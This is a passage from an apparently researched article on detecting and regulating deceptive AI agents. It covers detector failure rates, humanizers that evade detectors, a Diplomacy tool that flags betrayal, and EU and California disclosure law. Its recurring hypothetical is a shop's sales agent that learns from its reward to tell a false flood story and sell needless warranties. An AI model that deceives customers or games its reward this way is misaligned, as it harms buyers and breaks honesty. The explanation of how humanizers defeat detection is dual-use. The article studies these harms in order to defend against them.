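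*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested two commercial detectors on the abstracts of academic papers. Pangram flagged 14.9% of original abstracts from 2023 to 2025 and GPTZero flagged 8.9%, far above the false-alarm rates of under 1% that detector companies advertise. Some of those abstracts may have been written with help from an AI, so the true false-alarm rates could be lower. Both detectors missed more than 96% of the AI versions of the abstracts after a "humanizer", a program that rewrites AI text to look human, had processed them. The humanizer's maker offers customers a refund if a detector catches its output.

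Suppose a dating app scanned 1,000 accounts, ten of them run by AI agents using a humanizer. At GPTZero's rates, the app would flag about 88 of the 990 real people and probably none of the agents. Chat messages are also much shorter than abstracts, so a detector would have less text to analyze.

Even a perfect detector of machine-written text would give the partner little evidence of whether the sender means harm. Workers in scam compounds use ChatGPT to polish or translate the messages they send to victims, and plenty of honest people use it in the same way.

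Alternatively, AI providers can mark their text as they generate it with a signal that software can read, which EU law now requires. Systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The marks must withstand ordinary editing and deliberate attacks as far as technically feasible. They should help identify text from companies that obey the law, but a criminal can run an open model on a private computer and skip the step that adds the mark.

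### Warning the partner about a suspicious offer

A tool could also assess an offer regardless of who wrote it. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, built one for Diplomacy that can help players recognise bad proposals. It uses CICERO's estimates of how much each move is worth to each player, which also helped CICERO choose its own proposals.

Suppose Austria asks Italy to attack Turkey and promises to support the attack. The tool first translates the message into moves for both players. It then compares them with the moves Italy would otherwise make and with a possible betrayal by Austria. Let $I$ and $A$ be Italy's and Austria's expected scores, which depend on whether Italy accepts or ignores the proposal and on whether Austria keeps its promise or betrays Italy. The tool calculates three quantities:

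$$\text{Bait} = I(\text{accept}, \text{keep}) - I(\text{ignore}, \text{keep})$$

$$\text{Switch} = I(\text{accept}, \text{keep}) - I(\text{accept}, \text{betray})$$

$$\text{Edge} = A(\text{accept}, \text{betray}) - A(\text{ignore}, \text{betray})$$

Bait is what Italy gains by accepting the proposal if Austria keeps its word. Switch is how much worse Italy does if it accepts and Austria betrays it than if Austria keeps the deal. Edge is what a treacherous Austria gains from Italy's trust. In an invented case, Italy expects 0.22 of the total score if both sides keep the deal, 0.19 if it ignores the proposal, and 0.13 if it accepts and Austria attacks. The bait is 0.03 and the switch is 0.09. If Italy's trust raises a treacherous Austria's score from 0.18 to 0.24, the edge is 0.06. A classifier uses these three numbers and the wording of the message to determine whether to flag it.

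The team tested the tool on 1,000 messages from games between people. The senders had marked 80 of the messages as lies when they sent them. The tool caught 19 of the 80 and wrongly flagged one true message, so its precision (the share of flagged messages that were lies) was 95% and its recall (the share of lies that it flagged) was 24%. Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, caught 44 of the lies, a recall of 55%. But it also flagged 412 true messages, so its precision was only 9.5% and a player who used it would soon learn to ignore its warnings.

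Of the 61 lies the tool missed, 41 contained no proposal that it could translate into moves. Such lies, including feigned loyalty and false excuses, can still do a lot of damage. On a larger collection of games, the tool flagged 1.4% of messages, and human checkers agreed with it 73% of the time.

Wongkamjan and colleagues wanted their tool to catch as many lies as possible, but it caught only a quarter of them. People are also bad at detecting lies, as the team's 2024 games showed. The tool could still be useful because it is nearly always right when it flags a lie, though the team has not yet tested whether players who receive its warnings make better decisions.

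The approach can help shoppers spot a bad offer even when every sentence in the sales pitch is true. If 4 in 100 machines need a $180 pump within five years, insurance against that is worth about $7.20. A customer's own AI assistant could point this out when the shop's agent asks for $60, but it would need the repair figures. In Diplomacy, the rules define a good result, and CICERO had learned to estimate it from a vast number of games, but nobody has an equally good model of what a warranty is worth to a particular household.

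### What the law requires the agent to say

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems so that people who interact with them know they are dealing with an AI. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force a few days earlier, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 but left this duty unchanged (Goodwin, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026).

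The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret Article 50 but do not bind the courts. An agent that negotiates or makes purchases should disclose both that it is an AI and whom it acts for. A notice buried in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is the word "assistant" alone. A provider can omit the notice only when there is "almost no doubt left" that the person is dealing with a machine. One notice is usually enough, but companion apps and AI financial advisers will probably have to repeat it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small firms.

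The duty does not cover employees who use AI to help write messages they review and send themselves. It also exempts systems that exist only for research. The Commission gives the example of a study testing whether people can tell an AI from a human in conversation. CICERO's developers gave this purpose as one of their reasons for not telling its opponents that they were playing an AI. The same experiment would probably be lawful in the EU today.

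The washing machine shop could comply by having its agent say, "I'm an AI acting for the shop." The agent would not have to add that it earns a point for every warranty it sells, although the disclosure that halved persuasion in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment was a fuller one of this kind.

California's laws also concentrate on identity. A 2018 law forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. An operator that discloses the bot is not liable under that law. A 2025 law requires operators of companion chatbots to tell users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled, to remind users they know to be minors of this at least every three hours, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. The 2025 law excludes bots that a business uses only for customer service,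 and it does not specifically forbid a chatbot from making an adult feel guilty for saying goodbye.

### What a deceived customer would have to prove

If the shop's agent says that it is an AI and then claims that one in five machines floods the kitchen, several laws with different requirements might apply.

| Law | What somebody has to show | Does it cover the flood story? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | The provider did not ensure that people knew they faced an AI | No |
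| EU AI Act, Article 5 | A manipulative or deceptive technique distorted a decision and caused, or was likely to cause, significant harm | Probably not |
| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | A misleading claim or omission was likely to affect an average consumer's decision | Yes |
| California's 2018 bot law | Somebody used a bot to mislead people about what it was, in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence a vote | No |
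| US Federal Trade Commission Act | A claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice | Yes |
| Fraud, in most US states | Somebody knowingly lied to make the customer rely on the lie, and she did so and lost money | Only if the shop knew |

Article 5 is the AI Act's most direct provision on manipulation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the article does not require intent, so it could apply to an agent that learned the flood story from its reward. A shop could escape the ban if the effect was incidental and the shop had taken suitable steps to prevent it. The ban also excludes lawful persuasion, such as an open and accurate emotional appeal.

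The harder condition to meet is significant harm, which can be financial, physical or psychological. Regulators may consider how many people a system affects, but the effect on the individual must also be significant. An agent that talked someone out of their savings would probably meet this condition, but a shop's agent that sold needless 60-dollar warranties probably would not, even if it sold 100,000 of them.

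A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social and economic situation. The Commission's examples include deceptive personalised offers aimed at older people. The ban does not list ordinary anxiety, so an agent that told its flood story only to nervous customers would fall outside it unless their anxiety amounted to a disability.

The older consumer laws protect the customer better because they have no such threshold for harm. The EU directive requires proof only that the flood story was likely to change an average consumer's mind, not that it changed hers. The directive also prohibits misleading omissions, which should cover some paltering that a fact-checker would miss, such as an agent selling the warranty without mentioning the free two-year guarantee.

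Fraud law works against a scammer who orders an agent to lie, if the police can find the scammer. It is less suited to a shop that uses an agent to sell, because the agent can learn to lie while all the shop's staff believe it is being honest.

In July 2025 the EU also published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which Meta declined to sign. Signatories must assess four large-scale risks, including harmful manipulation, which may be one reason several developers now test for it. These are risks to society, so the code offers little to a single customer who is sold an unwanted warranty.

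### Enforcement so far

By early December 2026, the EU's duty to disclose a chatbot had applied for four months, and its duty to mark text from older systems had applied for three days. The ban in Article 5 has applied since February 2025, but the Future of Privacy Forum still explains it with the Commission's hypothetical examples, such as a toy that encourages children to attempt increasingly risky challenges.

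The best-known ruling about what a chatbot told a customer applied ordinary law. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot wrongly telling a grieving passenger that he could claim a reduced fare after his trip. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It awarded the passenger about 650 Canadian dollars for negligent misrepresentation, a claim that does not require an intention to deceive.

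That passenger discovered the error when the airline refused to pay, and he had a screenshot of the conversation. A customer who buys a warranty after hearing the flood story may never learn that it was false, and she may have no record of the conversation. To find cases like hers, a regulator would have to obtain the shop's transcripts and compare them with its repair records.
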